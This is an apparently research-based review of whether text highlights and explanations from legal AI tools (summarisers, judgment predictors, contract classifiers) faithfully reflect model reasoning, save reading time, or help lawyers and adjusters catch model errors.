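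A language model first reads the transcript and lists its key facts, which Farzi and colleagues call nuggets, each with the page and line numbers that support it. A model then compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. It also checks every citation in the summary for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, the summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gave the amount without specifying life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as insufficient.

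The reader sees the summary next to the transcript, with unsupported text highlighted and missing facts listed, and decides what to change. If she has two summaries to choose from, the prototype marks shared facts in green and facts found in only one in blue or yellow. It also lists facts that neither includes.

For the accident claim, this would be more useful than a link to page 3. The list would show "The grey car came out of a side road without its lights on" as missing, and the adjuster would see it even if she never opened the driver's statement. But this works only if the model put the fact on the list. The prototype used two models from the same company, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku for the evaluations, and related models might miss the same facts. A long transcript could also produce so many missing facts that users overlook the important ones. Farzi and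 colleagues propose letting users mark facts as vital, but the prototype doesn't do this yet.

They report no accuracy figures and no test with legal professionals, so it is unknown whether the prototype would help reviewers catch more errors. One of them works at Nextpoint, a company that supported the research.

The same design could work for claims files, which can contain witness testimony along with police reports and medical records. But none of the tests described here used claims files. Unless an insurer runs its own test, it has to take the vendor's word for how often the linked pages support a summary and how often the summary leaves out a detail like the grey car.

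## Do the highlights match the model's reasons and the lawyer's?

Researchers test whether highlights show what a model relied on by hiding passages and running the model again, but they have to ask lawyers whether the highlights show what a lawyer would rely on. In January 2026, Namazov and colleagues did both with the same highlights from human rights cases. One method, MaRC, scored well in the test on the model, but a legal expert rejected most of the passages it highlighted. The reasons for this disagreement affect how an adjuster should interpret a highlight that looks wrong.

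### Two scores for faithfulness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness compare the model's confidence in its output across different versions of the text. Let p(text) be its confidence on the full text, p(R) its confidence on the rationale R alone, and p(rest) its confidence on what remains after the program hides the rationale. Then:

sufficiency(R) = 1 − max(0, p(text) − p(R))

comprehensiveness(R) = max(0, p(text) − p(rest))

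These raw scores depend on how confident the model is when it has nothing to go on. The normalised versions therefore bring in p(blank), its confidence on a text with every word masked:

sufficiency(blank) = 1 − max(0, p(text) − p(blank))

normalised sufficiency = [sufficiency(R) − sufficiency(blank)] / [1 − sufficiency(blank)]

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness(R) / [1 − sufficiency(blank)]

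Suppose the model's confidence in "insured liable" is 0.90 on the whole statement, 0.70 on the highlighted text alone, 0.60 on the rest of the statement and 0.50 on blank text. The highlight's sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80, and the blank text's is 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is then (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

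The whole statement raises the model's confidence by 0.40 over a blank page. The highlighted text alone produces half of that rise (sufficiency), and removing it from the statement eliminates three-quarters of the rise (comprehensiveness). Researchers report both scores because either can mislead on its own. If the driver mentions the radio twice and the program highlights only one mention, sufficiency may be high while comprehensiveness is close to zero, because the other mention remains when the highlighted one is removed.

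Longer highlights tend to score better, and marking the entire document gives a perfect 1 on both measures, so methods can be compared fairly only if they mark similar amounts of text. The normalised scores are also undefined if the model is as confident on blank text as on the real document, because the formulas then divide by zero.

### Correcting the human rights data

Namazov and colleagues had to build a new dataset before testing any highlights, because older collections of cases from the European Court of Human Rights had misleading labels. A 2019 collection listed 5,263 cases as having no violation, but only 1,143 belonged in that category. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected the application without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. In a few, an award to the applicant implied a violation. A 2021 collection had only 40 such errors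 among 1,045 cases.

This affects explanations as well as accuracy. A model trained on the 2019 labels could learn to recognise applicants who had not first tried their national courts, which is a ground for inadmissibility. A highlight on that fact would be faithful to the model, but the user would take it as a reason why the state had done nothing wrong, when it is the reason the court refused to hear the case.

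The new dataset draws on the court's database up to December 2025. It contains 1,573 cases without a violation and 15,221 with one, and the researchers sampled 1,573 of the latter to balance the two groups. They trained LEGAL-BERT to tell the groups apart, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. It scored 0.83 on Article 8, which protects private and family life, and 0.76 on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. LEGAL-BERT is old and small by 2026 standards, but it beat the two alternatives they tried, including the newer ModernBERT.

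### Which method is the most faithful?

The table gives the main scores. The last two columns give the model's F1 scores for classifying cases from the highlighted text alone and from the rest of the text alone. With good highlights, the first score should be high and the second low.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, marked text only | F1, marked text removed |
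|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC is far ahead on the two normalised scores, even though it marked less text than ISR (about 520 tokens per judgment, compared with about 570). But high scores are to be expected from MaRC, because it searches for passages that make the model confident when they are present and unsure when they are removed, which is almost exactly what the two scores measure. ISR shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It selects passages by how much the output changes when they are removed, and it scores well on comprehensiveness but hardly better than random marking on sufficiency.

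A search of this kind can find fragments that happen to push the model towards an answer, even if they had little effect in the full document. The F1 scores give some reason to suspect this happened with MaRC. The model kept much of its confidence when given only MaRC's passages, but its F1 score was only 0.58. It scored 0.73 on the passages that attention picked out, nearly as high as on the full text.

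Hiding randomly chosen passages reduced the confidence the model had gained from the text by 45%, which suggests that the model reacts to the removal of text in itself. The methods also mark different amounts of text, which can affect the normalised scores. To rule this out, Namazov and colleagues ran another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), which hides the same share of words under each method, trains a new model on the remaining text, and measures how much worse that model performs. Attention came out best, and ISR beat MaRC.

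MaRC does best on the normalised scores, attention on ROAR and on F1 with only the marked text, and LIME on F1 with the marked text removed. These tests measure somewhat different things. ROAR shows whether the marked words carry information about outcomes that a new model can't recover from the rest of the text, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them. A vendor could truthfully call any of the three methods the most faithful, so a buyer should ask which test the claim rests on.

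### What the legal expert made of the passages

To compare the highlights with human reasoning, one legal expert read the facts of ten cases, five on Article 6 and five on Article 8, and marked the passages that supported a violation. Another expert then judged three sets of passages, one marked by the first expert, one by MaRC and one by ISR, without seeing the rest of the case. This expert decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

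MaRC's passages were neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's were neither in nine. The expert complained of nouns without verbs, sentences without subjects and clauses that broke off, such as "stated that, based". Sometimes the crucial word was just outside the highlight. The expert's comment on ISR's selection from a Russian property case was "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

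The first expert marked 91 passages, mostly whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches of text, while ISR marked 108 and MaRC 168. The expert's passages totalled 3,959 tokens, against 5,183 for MaRC, but Namazov and colleagues describe them as far more sufficient. They also presented events in order, which matters in fair-trial cases because a lawyer needs to know what happened when to judge whether a court took too long.

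Some of MaRC's highlights made sense. In a Slovak case about the sale of a flat, it marked that a court had repeatedly adjourned hearings because the defendant hadn't appeared, which a lawyer looking for unreasonable delay would want to know. But the highlights around it were fragments of other sentences, and the reader had to reconstruct the dispute from them.

### Language models as judges

This small study cost thousands of euros, and in a training round each decision took an expert about an hour. Namazov and colleagues therefore had three language models (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2) judge the same 30 sets of passages and compared their judgments with the expert's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

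Llama did best, with a kappa of 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient, but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.71. On whether the passages supported a violation, its best kappa was 0.29, which could be due to chance. Gemma scored −0.23 on that question, worse than chance. Showing the models the expert's verdicts on four other cases raised Gemma's agreement with the expert but lowered Llama's.

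The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. Given a polished version of the expert's comments on other cases, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. In this case, a firm that treated agreement between the two models as confirmation would have been badly misled.

All three models did reject the fragments from the Russian case, so they can recognise obvious gibberish. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may come closer to expert judgment. Anyone who wants to use a model in place of lawyers would still have to show this by comparing its verdicts with lawyers' verdicts on the same kind of document.

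### Is the expert's verdict fair to the methods?

Ten cases judged by one expert are very little evidence. Seven failures in ten are statistically compatible with a true failure rate between about 35% and 93%, and the difference between seven and nine failures could easily be due to chance. The expert also saw the passages without context, whereas an adjuster sees a highlight inside the document and can read on.

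Results from the training round partly answer this objection. Several legal experts judged each passage separately, with the case in front of them, so they could look up who "he" was. They had to count a passage as supporting if it gave even some support to a violation. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 counted as supporting. The experts agreed with each other fairly well on MaRC's passages and moderately on ISR's. These figures come from five other cases and an earlier version of the study, and the researchers dropped the measure because a single passage shows so little about the outcome. Still, the figures make it unlikely that one harsh judge or the missing context alone produced the main result.

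Presentation probably explains part of the gap. ISR's settings allowed it to mark fragments of sentences. In the researchers' examples, the machine passages are in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation and "UNK" where the software hadn't recognised a character, while the human passages keep their normal spelling. The expert could easily have guessed which were which. Widening every fragment to a full sentence would surely have made the machine passages look better, but nobody has measured how much of the gap this would close.

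Even with better presentation, the expert could also judge only whether the highlights were plausible. If the model did respond to dates and paragraph numbers, a highlight on "on 28" would accurately show an absurd way of deciding cases. So we can't tell from the seven and nine rejections whether the highlights misrepresented the model or faithfully showed a bad one.

### Absurd cues in Swiss appeals

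Researchers can test whether models use absurd cues by changing one and seeing whether the prediction changes. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) examined models that predict from the facts whether Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court approved or dismissed a case. They replaced the lower court's name with another court's and left the rest of the text alone. The name takes up about 7 words in texts that average 350.

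Depending on the model and the language, swapping the court's name changed a predicted approval to a dismissal in up to 4.9% of cases, and a dismissal to an approval in up to 4.8%. No lawyer would accept a court's name as a reason for the result. A highlight on it would seem as irrelevant as one on the driver's phone call, but would be just as useful for showing what the model relied on. Baumgartner (2022), in *From Occlusion to Transparency*, the thesis behind this work, found no distinct pattern by legal area, canton or region, so a user couldn't correct for the effect with a simple rule.

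Santosh and colleagues also compared the models with legal experts. Two law students and a lawyer read 108 decisions in German, French and Italian and marked which parts of the facts supported the judgment and which opposed it. Most studies collect only supporting passages, so few can test whether a model treats opposing evidence as opposing. The researchers hid one to four sentences at a time. They counted the hidden text as supporting if the model's confidence fell and as opposing if it rose.

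The F1 scores were low, but they are hard to interpret because the experts had marked far more text as supporting in some languages than in others. The table therefore includes a baseline, calculated from the paper's counts, which is the score a program would get by labelling a random half of the hidden passages "supports" or "opposes". All scores are out of 100.

| Language | Supports: best model | Supports: random half | Opposes: best model | Opposes: random half |
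|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.0 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| French | 48.5 | 43.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Italian | 19.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The French score of 48.5 is only a little above the random baseline, although it looks like the best result. The models could recognise supporting text to some extent, most clearly in Italian, but they did no better than chance on opposing text. In the accident claim, hiding the grey car would then be as likely to lower the model's confidence in "insured liable" as to raise it.

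The scoring may be too hard on the models when their predictions are wrong. The experts marked text that supported the court's judgment, while the change in confidence shows which text supported the model's prediction. In those cases, text that supports the judgment counts against the prediction, so the scoring could treat a faithful explanation as a mistake.

A more accurate model didn't always agree more with the experts about which text mattered. Adding machine-translated cases to one model's training data raised its F1 for predicting German outcomes from 68.7 to 70.6 but lowered its F1 for recognising supporting text from 27.0 to 22.0. A vendor's accuracy figures therefore don't show whether a new version relies on better reasons than the old one.

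### Paragraphs that the court itself cited

To avoid paying expert annotators, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the paragraphs of the facts that the European Court of Human Rights had cited in its reasons. A program can find these paragraphs. They checked whether integrated gradients and the contrastive method scored those paragraphs higher than the others.

They hardly did. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in size, and some were in the wrong direction. Random scores produced correlations of up to 0.045. The court doesn't necessarily cite every fact that influenced it, so a perfect match would be too much to expect, but these correlations are close to zero.

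The model in this study had to distinguish violations from claims that the court had rejected and from articles that nobody had invoked. It was very poor at recognising rejected claims, with an F1 of 17 out of 100. In one case, a father complained about proceedings over contact with his daughter, and the model correctly predicted that he had received a fair trial. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph said that a court had dismissed his request because he hadn't submitted the required documents. This was a good reason for the prediction, and the human rights court had cited it too. But the second-ranked paragraph reported that the person who was supposed to bring the child to meetings had refused to cooperate. The top-ranked paragraph under integrated gradients was an order granting the father four hours of contact a week, which noted that the girl had been pleased to see him.

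Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe these paragraphs as relevant to the case but not necessarily to the predicted result. They are much more readable than MaRC's fragments, which supports the suspicion that short fragments made the expert's verdict worse. But relevance is a low standard, since most paragraphs in a statement of facts are included because they matter to the dispute. A user who sees a highlighted passage that favours the father beside a prediction against him has to work out whether the model misread the passage, gave other passages more weight, or never relied on it.

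The researchers also tried to remove legal concepts from the model's internal representation of a case, to see whether its predictions would get worse. They found no significant effect and concluded that the model doesn't reliably reason in legal terms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The measurements seem to be very noisy, since the removals that caused the largest fall in F1, a big drop of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, also raised the corresponding score on another set of cases from 0.13 to as much as 0.50. Also, for many of the concepts, the test for their presence found nothing even before the removal, perhaps because the model had never represented them or because the test was too simple to find them.

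### When lawyers rate the methods

Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) took a more direct approach in *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, asking legal professionals to judge how accurate the explanations from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were for a legal text classifier. Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020) had adapted Grad-CAM, a gradient method first developed for images, to legal documents in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*.

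Such ratings measure plausibility and can help a designer choose a readable display. But a method could get the best ratings by marking "negligent" and "breach" in every document, regardless of which words the classifier had used.

Lawyers don't fully agree on the right passages either. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues found low agreement between models and experts explaining legal outcomes, and also among the experts. The passages chosen by the Swiss annotators overlapped a lot, but the annotators had read the court's reasoning first and still found opposing passages hard to identify. Some mismatch between a model and a single lawyer is therefore normal, and a fair test compares it with the mismatch between two lawyers.

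### What a mismatch tells the user

When a highlight looks wrong to an adjuster, the program may have marked text the model didn't use or cut a useful sentence down to a useless fragment, or the model may have relied on something irrelevant. If the software lets her edit the text, she can often find out which by deleting the marked passage, or replacing it with something harmless, and running the model again. If removing an irrelevant passage reverses the output, the model depended on it, and she should decide the claim as though she had no prediction. If the output stays the same, she has learned less, because another passage may state the same fact.

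A mismatch doesn't show that the output is wrong. The human rights classifier was right in roughly three-quarters of cases, even though the expert found most of the passages useless. An absurd highlight is evidence of an error only if absurd highlights are more common on wrong outputs than on correct ones. If a model is right on 80 of 100 claims and 90% of its highlights look absurd whether it is right or wrong, then 72 of the 90 absurd highlights accompany correct outputs. That is the same 80% as for all claims, so the absurd highlights don't help a professional find the errors. If instead 10% of the highlights on correct outputs and 60% of those on wrong ones looked absurd, she would see 20 absurd highlights, and 12 of them would mark a real error.

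For the organisation that buys the software, a mismatch across many documents is more serious than one on a single claim. It suggests that the model's accuracy depends on patterns in old cases that are unrelated to the rules, and those patterns can change suddenly. If an insurer moves accident reporting from the phone to an app, a model that relied on same-day phone calls will get worse, even though liability law hasn't changed. Resck and colleagues complain that papers on legal language models generally don't use the models' explanations to learn about the systems' limits. Learning about those limits is probably the most valuable use an insurer could make of absurd highlights.

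## Do highlights save time or change how people read?

Highlights that lawyers would reject as reasons for a prediction may help them navigate a long document. Three studies tested this with a tool that Thomson Reuters built for its editors. The tool writes one-sentence summaries of complaints, the documents that start civil lawsuits.

The editors are trained lawyers who monitor new cases and summarise what each plaintiff alleges. Complaints run from 10 to 100 pages, so the company trained a neural network to summarise them, using 800,000 cases with editors' summaries. The editors then corrected the network's summaries instead of writing their own. In a blind test, they considered about 75% of its summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by colleagues. They still had to go through the whole complaint to find the bad summaries.

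Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tried two kinds of highlights to speed up this check. Attention highlights come from the network itself. For each word t of the summary, the network spreads attention weights a over the words of the complaint, and the program averages the weights that each complaint word j receives:

score of word j = (a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + a_Tⱼ) / T

where T is the number of words in the summary. The program smooths the scores over five neighbouring words and displays them as lighter or darker blue. "Source highlights" ignore the network. The program looks for the sentences of the complaint that share the most two-word sequences with the finished summary, and marks them in a single shade.

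The network reads only the first 4,800 tokens of a complaint, so the program leaves everything after that unmarked.

### Two editors and 44 complaints

Norkute and colleagues recruited two editors with more than ten years' experience of the editorial software. In the first round, each editor reviewed 11 summaries with attention highlights and 11 without. The summaries that had highlights for one editor had none for the other. Three weeks later, the editors did the same with 22 new cases and source highlights. The software timed them without their knowledge. The table gives the median seconds per case.

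| Round and condition | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, attention highlights | 73 | 84 | 83 |
| First round, no highlights | 132 | 171 | 148 |
| Second round, source highlights | 117 | 130 | 118 |
| Second round, no highlights | 72 | 128 | 120 |

Attention highlights cut the median time by 44%. When Norkute and colleagues compared the two editors' times case by case, the median saving was 37%. Both editors were faster with highlights, although one began with them and the other began without them, so practice can't easily explain the saving. Each editor had highlights on a different set of cases, so an easier set can't explain it either.

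Source highlights saved almost no time, but this doesn't show that they are worse than attention highlights. Without any highlights, the first editor took 132 seconds per case in one round and 72 in the other, and 72 seconds is as fast as the same editor worked with attention highlights. If an editor's speed can vary that much between two sets of 11 cases, comparisons across the rounds are weak evidence.

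Nobody rated the summaries the editors handed in, either, so an editor who missed an error but finished in half the usual time would have counted as a success. Norkute and colleagues suggest having independent reviewers rate the edited summaries in a later study.

### What the editors said about trust

Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries with attention highlights, but were neutral about whether they trusted those with source highlights. One explained that the many shades of blue gave the impression that the software had looked at the whole case, which "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". But the software did not look at all of any complaint longer than 4,800 tokens.

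An editor also described seeing only light blue and no injuries, and feeling confident that the program would have shaded any there were. This saves a lot of reading, but it is safe only if the program reliably shades injuries, which the study didn't test.

With source highlights, the editors worried that they weren't doing their full job as reviewers, and sometimes spent extra time checking that the one marked passage was the right one. Norkute and colleagues count this as a drawback. But if the company wants editors to catch errors, it may need them to doubt the highlight and read on.

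Attention highlights helped an editor notice and correct one error, a summary that described a car accident when the case was really an insurance dispute. This is what supporters of highlights hope for, but we can't tell from one anecdote how many other errors the editors caught or missed.

### Where readers spent their time

If highlights save time because people skip the unmarked text, they miss sentences like the one about the grey car. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (XAI means explainable AI), an experiment in which law students answered questions about three complaints. All the students in this comparison saw the tool's summary, and some also saw attention highlights.

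Every second, the software recorded the top and bottom lines visible on the student's screen, and the researchers used this to calculate the share of reading time each part of the complaint was on screen. The shares were nearly the same with and without highlights. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 0.04 for each complaint, which could easily be chance.

In one of the three complaints, students with highlights also moved through the text more steadily from beginning to end. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, overstates the evidence. The test treated thousands of moments of reading as separate observations, although they came from at most 206 people, and the researchers applied it only to the complaint where a straight line looked like a good fit.

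Nielsen and colleagues conclude that highlights need not lead lawyers to give up their professional judgment. The main result suggests that students didn't skip whole sections. But a screen shows many lines at once, so the text around the blue words stays visible for just as long even if a student doesn't read it. The method therefore can't detect a student who jumps from the radio sentence to the next blue passage and misses the grey car in between.

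Eye tracking can show whether highlights change how people read. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 study by Chi and colleagues in which about half of all fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, fell on highlighted areas. The highlights drew readers' eyes whether or not the marked text was important. More reassuringly, readers in a 2017 study by Yeari and colleagues also looked at important unmarked words. Huth and colleagues' own experiment had 12 participants and used texts of about 100 words. Highlights did not significantly change reading time or recall of facts, but participants felt more rushed with them. None of these studies used legal documents.

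### The experiment with 206 law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports how fast and how well the students worked. In the experiment, run in early 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each of 206 students from nine US law schools to receive the summary, the highlights, both or neither.

Everyone read the same three complaints, which concerned racial discrimination at work, a dispute between the owners of a property company, and debt collection. The complaint stayed on the screen while they answered 20 multiple-choice questions, such as what job the plaintiff had done or why a transfer of shares was invalid. For each complaint, they also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. They worked on their own computers without a time limit and received $20 regardless of how well they did.

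Students without any AI help took 1,338 seconds on average, and students with only highlights took 941, or about 30% less. The summary alone made no difference. Students with both highlights and the summary were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlights alone. Nielsen and colleagues infer that there can be too much AI assistance. The evidence is weak, since they report only p < 0.1 for the difference between highlights alone and both together, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

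The paper gives no confidence interval for the 30% saving. The p-value of 0.01 for the difference in means implies an interval of very roughly 100 to 700 seconds, or 7% to 52%. So highlights probably saved time, but the true saving could be much smaller or larger than 30%. The researchers registered their study plan in advance, but they label these time comparisons post hoc, meaning the plan did not include them.

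The analysis included every student, even three who took more than an hour, perhaps because they left their desks. The researchers omitted those three from a chart but kept their times in the averages. If all three were in the group without AI, they could account for two minutes or more of the six-and-a-half-minute difference. A second test, which compares ranks and so is barely affected by extreme values, still found a clear difference between highlights and no AI. The long sessions therefore can't explain the whole effect, though they may have inflated it.

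Average accuracy on the questions ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. Nielsen and colleagues call these results statistically equivalent, but their test could only rule out differences larger than half a standard deviation, which is about 7 percentage points, or between one and two of the 20 questions. A law firm might not accept seven more wrong answers per hundred in exchange for the time saved.

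They found no effect on their other measures of quality either. The students rated the plaintiffs' chances similarly, wrote explanations of similar length and complexity, and were about as likely to scroll to the end of the complaint. These are indirect measures, since a long explanation can be wrong and students can scroll past a paragraph without reading it.

### Why the students were faster

The highlights may have saved time because they contained the answers. Nielsen and colleagues doubt this explanation, because students with highlights were no more accurate on questions whose answers the program had marked. But they also suggest that students kept looking until they found the right passage, however long it took. If so, a highlighted answer would make students faster but no more accurate, and testing the explanation would require comparing the time they spent on questions with marked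 and unmarked answers.

*Scim* (2022) compared a program that highlights scientific papers for skimming with an ordinary document reader, in a test with 19 people. When a highlight contained the answer, they took 94 seconds with the program and 127 with the ordinary reader. When the answer was outside the highlights, they took 95 and 108 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. They could keep trying until they found the right answer, so this also shows how highlights can save time without changing accuracy.

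Overconfidence could also explain the students' speed. About a third of them rated their own performance, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between groups. But with 68 people spread over four groups, only a large difference would have shown up.

### Only complaints with good summaries

The most important limit of the 2024 experiment is the choice of complaints. Thomson Reuters supplied 100 random complaints with the tool's output, and two attorneys independently judged whether each summary was ready to publish. The researchers picked three complaints from the 58 whose summaries both attorneys approved. They wanted to study AI assistance of a good standard, and they call the effect of AI mistakes a key subject for future research. The experiment therefore shows how fast people work when the AI is right, but not what happens with the other 42 complaints, whose summaries at least one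 attorney did not approve.

The highlights are based on attention weights, which come from the same computation as the summary, so a network that summarizes a complaint incorrectly may also have given weight to the wrong passages. The editor who corrected the car-accident summary was lucky that the highlighted text was still mostly relevant.

The students who had only highlights never saw the summary that the blue words were meant to explain. They had no AI output to judge, so for them the highlights were only a reading aid. Similarly, if the adjuster received the driver's statement with the radio sentence marked and had to say what the driver was doing before the collision, she would answer quickly and correctly without being asked whether "insured liable" was the right decision.

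### Later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the experiment since. In the closest later study, *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reading program for people without legal training. It shows a court judgment with a summary, a timeline and a diagram of the reasoning, all linked to passages in the original. Sixteen Chinese readers each answered questions about two theft judgments, reading one in this program and the other in an ordinary PDF reader.

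Readers took 10.4 minutes with the program and 14.7 with the PDF, a saving of 29%. The 95% interval for the saving runs from 0.9 to 7.6 minutes. They scored about one point higher out of ten with the program, but that difference could be due to chance. The saving is close to the 30% in the earlier experiment, but this is probably a coincidence, since this study tested a whole program at once. Eleven of the 16 readers ranked the summary as the program's most useful part, and some complained about dense highlighting.

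Results are less encouraging for highlights that explain predictions. The eight adjusters in Kenny and Shah's pilot were only about 11% faster with a prediction and a highlight. Nielsen and colleagues point out that Branting's experiment found no demonstrable gain in speed from attention highlights on predicted legal decisions.

### When faster reading is a warning

The students could usually tell when they had found the right passage, so a highlight that shortened their search did no harm. An adjuster checking a liability prediction can't tell in the same way when she has read enough. Once she has read the radio sentence, "insured liable" looks well supported, even if she has stopped too early.

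*HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", tested highlights on a task more like hers. In its method, a language model marks the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and each student saw only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

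| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Judged correctly when the model was right | 84% | 79% |
| Judged correctly when the model was wrong | 55% | 72% |

The students saved about a quarter of their time, much as the law students did, but they accepted many more wrong answers. With groups of about 30, the small improvement on correct answers could be chance, but the loss on wrong answers is less likely to be. The questions weren't legal, and a lawyer might be more careful, but the results are consistent with highlights making people stop checking too soon. *HoT* also cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues, in which good highlights reduced decision time and poor ones made people less accurate.

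*HoT* points out that models are usually right more than half the time, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. Taken at face value, the percentages imply that highlights do so when the model is right on more than about 75% of answers. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, readers with highlights would reject 51 fewer correct answers, accept 17 more wrong ones and save about four hours. That could be worthwhile for sorting routine emails. An insurer would have to weigh the cost of 17 more wrong liability decisions against the cost of four hours of an adjuster's time and 51 needless corrections.

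## Do highlights help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Few studies of legal work have counted how many wrong predictions people correct with and without highlights. In the most careful one, people with highlights corrected no more of the model's errors than people without them, and possibly fewer. Written explanations worked much better in an experiment with law-school admission questions, but when the model was wrong, people still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly.

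### Domain-name disputes and contracts

In *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication*, Branting, Yeh and colleagues proposed training models on past administrative decisions to find the important facts in new cases. They hypothesised that highlighting these facts would make citizens and decision makers better informed when they dealt with the process.

The team later tested attention highlights on domain-name disputes with 61 people. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports that the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of people's decisions. The researchers had hoped for a benefit, so they had reason to report any they found. But a test with 61 people can easily miss a moderate gain or loss, and unchanged overall accuracy could also hide a change in how often people caught the model's mistakes.

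The contract experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues is more informative because they counted decisions on right and wrong predictions separately. They recruited participants online who had a degree in administration and law and worked in legal roles. Each participant received up to six non-disclosure agreements, with one statement about each, and had seven minutes to decide whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. The model, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 language model, classifies 88.7% of such statements correctly.

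The researchers tried five versions of the task, with 35 to 40 people in each. People could reveal the model's prediction and its confidence only after a delay, which gave them time to think about the contract first. In the highlight version, they made a first decision, then saw the contract with the most important 5%, 10% or 20% of its words highlighted, and decided again. The researchers used gradient times input to score each word's importance. The table gives the share of statements people decided correctly.

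| Version | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| With an assigned role and a "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| As above, with feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| As above, with feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| As above, with feedback and influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

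The highlights version is best compared with the feedback version, because people in both learned the correct answer after each decision. With highlights, they did slightly better when the model was right but corrected only about half as many of its errors. However, the model makes few errors, so each percentage in the last column is probably based on only 20 to 35 decisions. For example, 4 out of 27 and 7 out of 26 would produce the two percentages. The share of errors corrected also halved when the researchers introduced the role and the "don't know" option, although people chose that option for only about 3% of statements. The experiment therefore gives no sign that highlights helped people correct errors, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

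A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people corrected fewer of the model's errors with highlights. If the model is right 88.7% of the time, the team-accuracy formula gives 0.887 × 0.842 + 0.113 × 0.269 = 77.7% for feedback alone and 0.887 × 0.870 + 0.113 × 0.148 = 78.8% with highlights, a gain of about one point. Both teams would also be about ten points less accurate than the model alone.

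When the model was wrong, people in every version chose the right answer less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible answers. When they and the model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Deference to the model accounts for only part of this, because people in the versions without explanations revealed the prediction for little more than half of the statements. They probably also misread some contracts in the same way as the model. The confidence figure could hardly have helped them spot the errors, since the researchers found no correlation between the model's confidence and whether it was right.

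### What people noticed when every prediction was wrong

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues then ran a smaller study using only statements that the model had got wrong. They warned participants that the model had most likely made a mistake. Twenty-three people saw highlights and 20 saw influential training examples, and each person was given up to two statements. Participants' comments suggest that the highlights most often helped them find the relevant part of the contract, even though the prediction was wrong.

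This suggests that the model often found the right clause but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which makes errors hard to recognise from the highlights. A lawyer who checks only whether the highlighted clause is relevant could easily approve a wrong answer.

Participants scored an F1 of only 34.2 out of 100 in this study, but some of the official answers were wrong. One of the researchers rechecked 29 examples and changed the official answer in 11 of them. On those 29, the participants' score rose from 34.9 to 79.4, and the model's from 0 to 27.3. The recheck favored the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning. Still, some of the "errors" that people failed to correct in the main experiment were probably not errors, so the error-recovery figures are likely too low.

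The researchers also tested whether language models could use highlights to recognise wrong predictions. They gave the models the contract, the statement and the prediction, with or without the highlights, and asked which cases to refer to a person. GPT-4o, which also received 30 examples, found 17.5% of the errors without highlights and 15.0% with them. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model found 10% without highlights and 5% with them. These differences are one or two errors out of about 40, and newer models might do better. But if the highlights on wrong predictions had been obviously worse, they would probably have helped at least a little.

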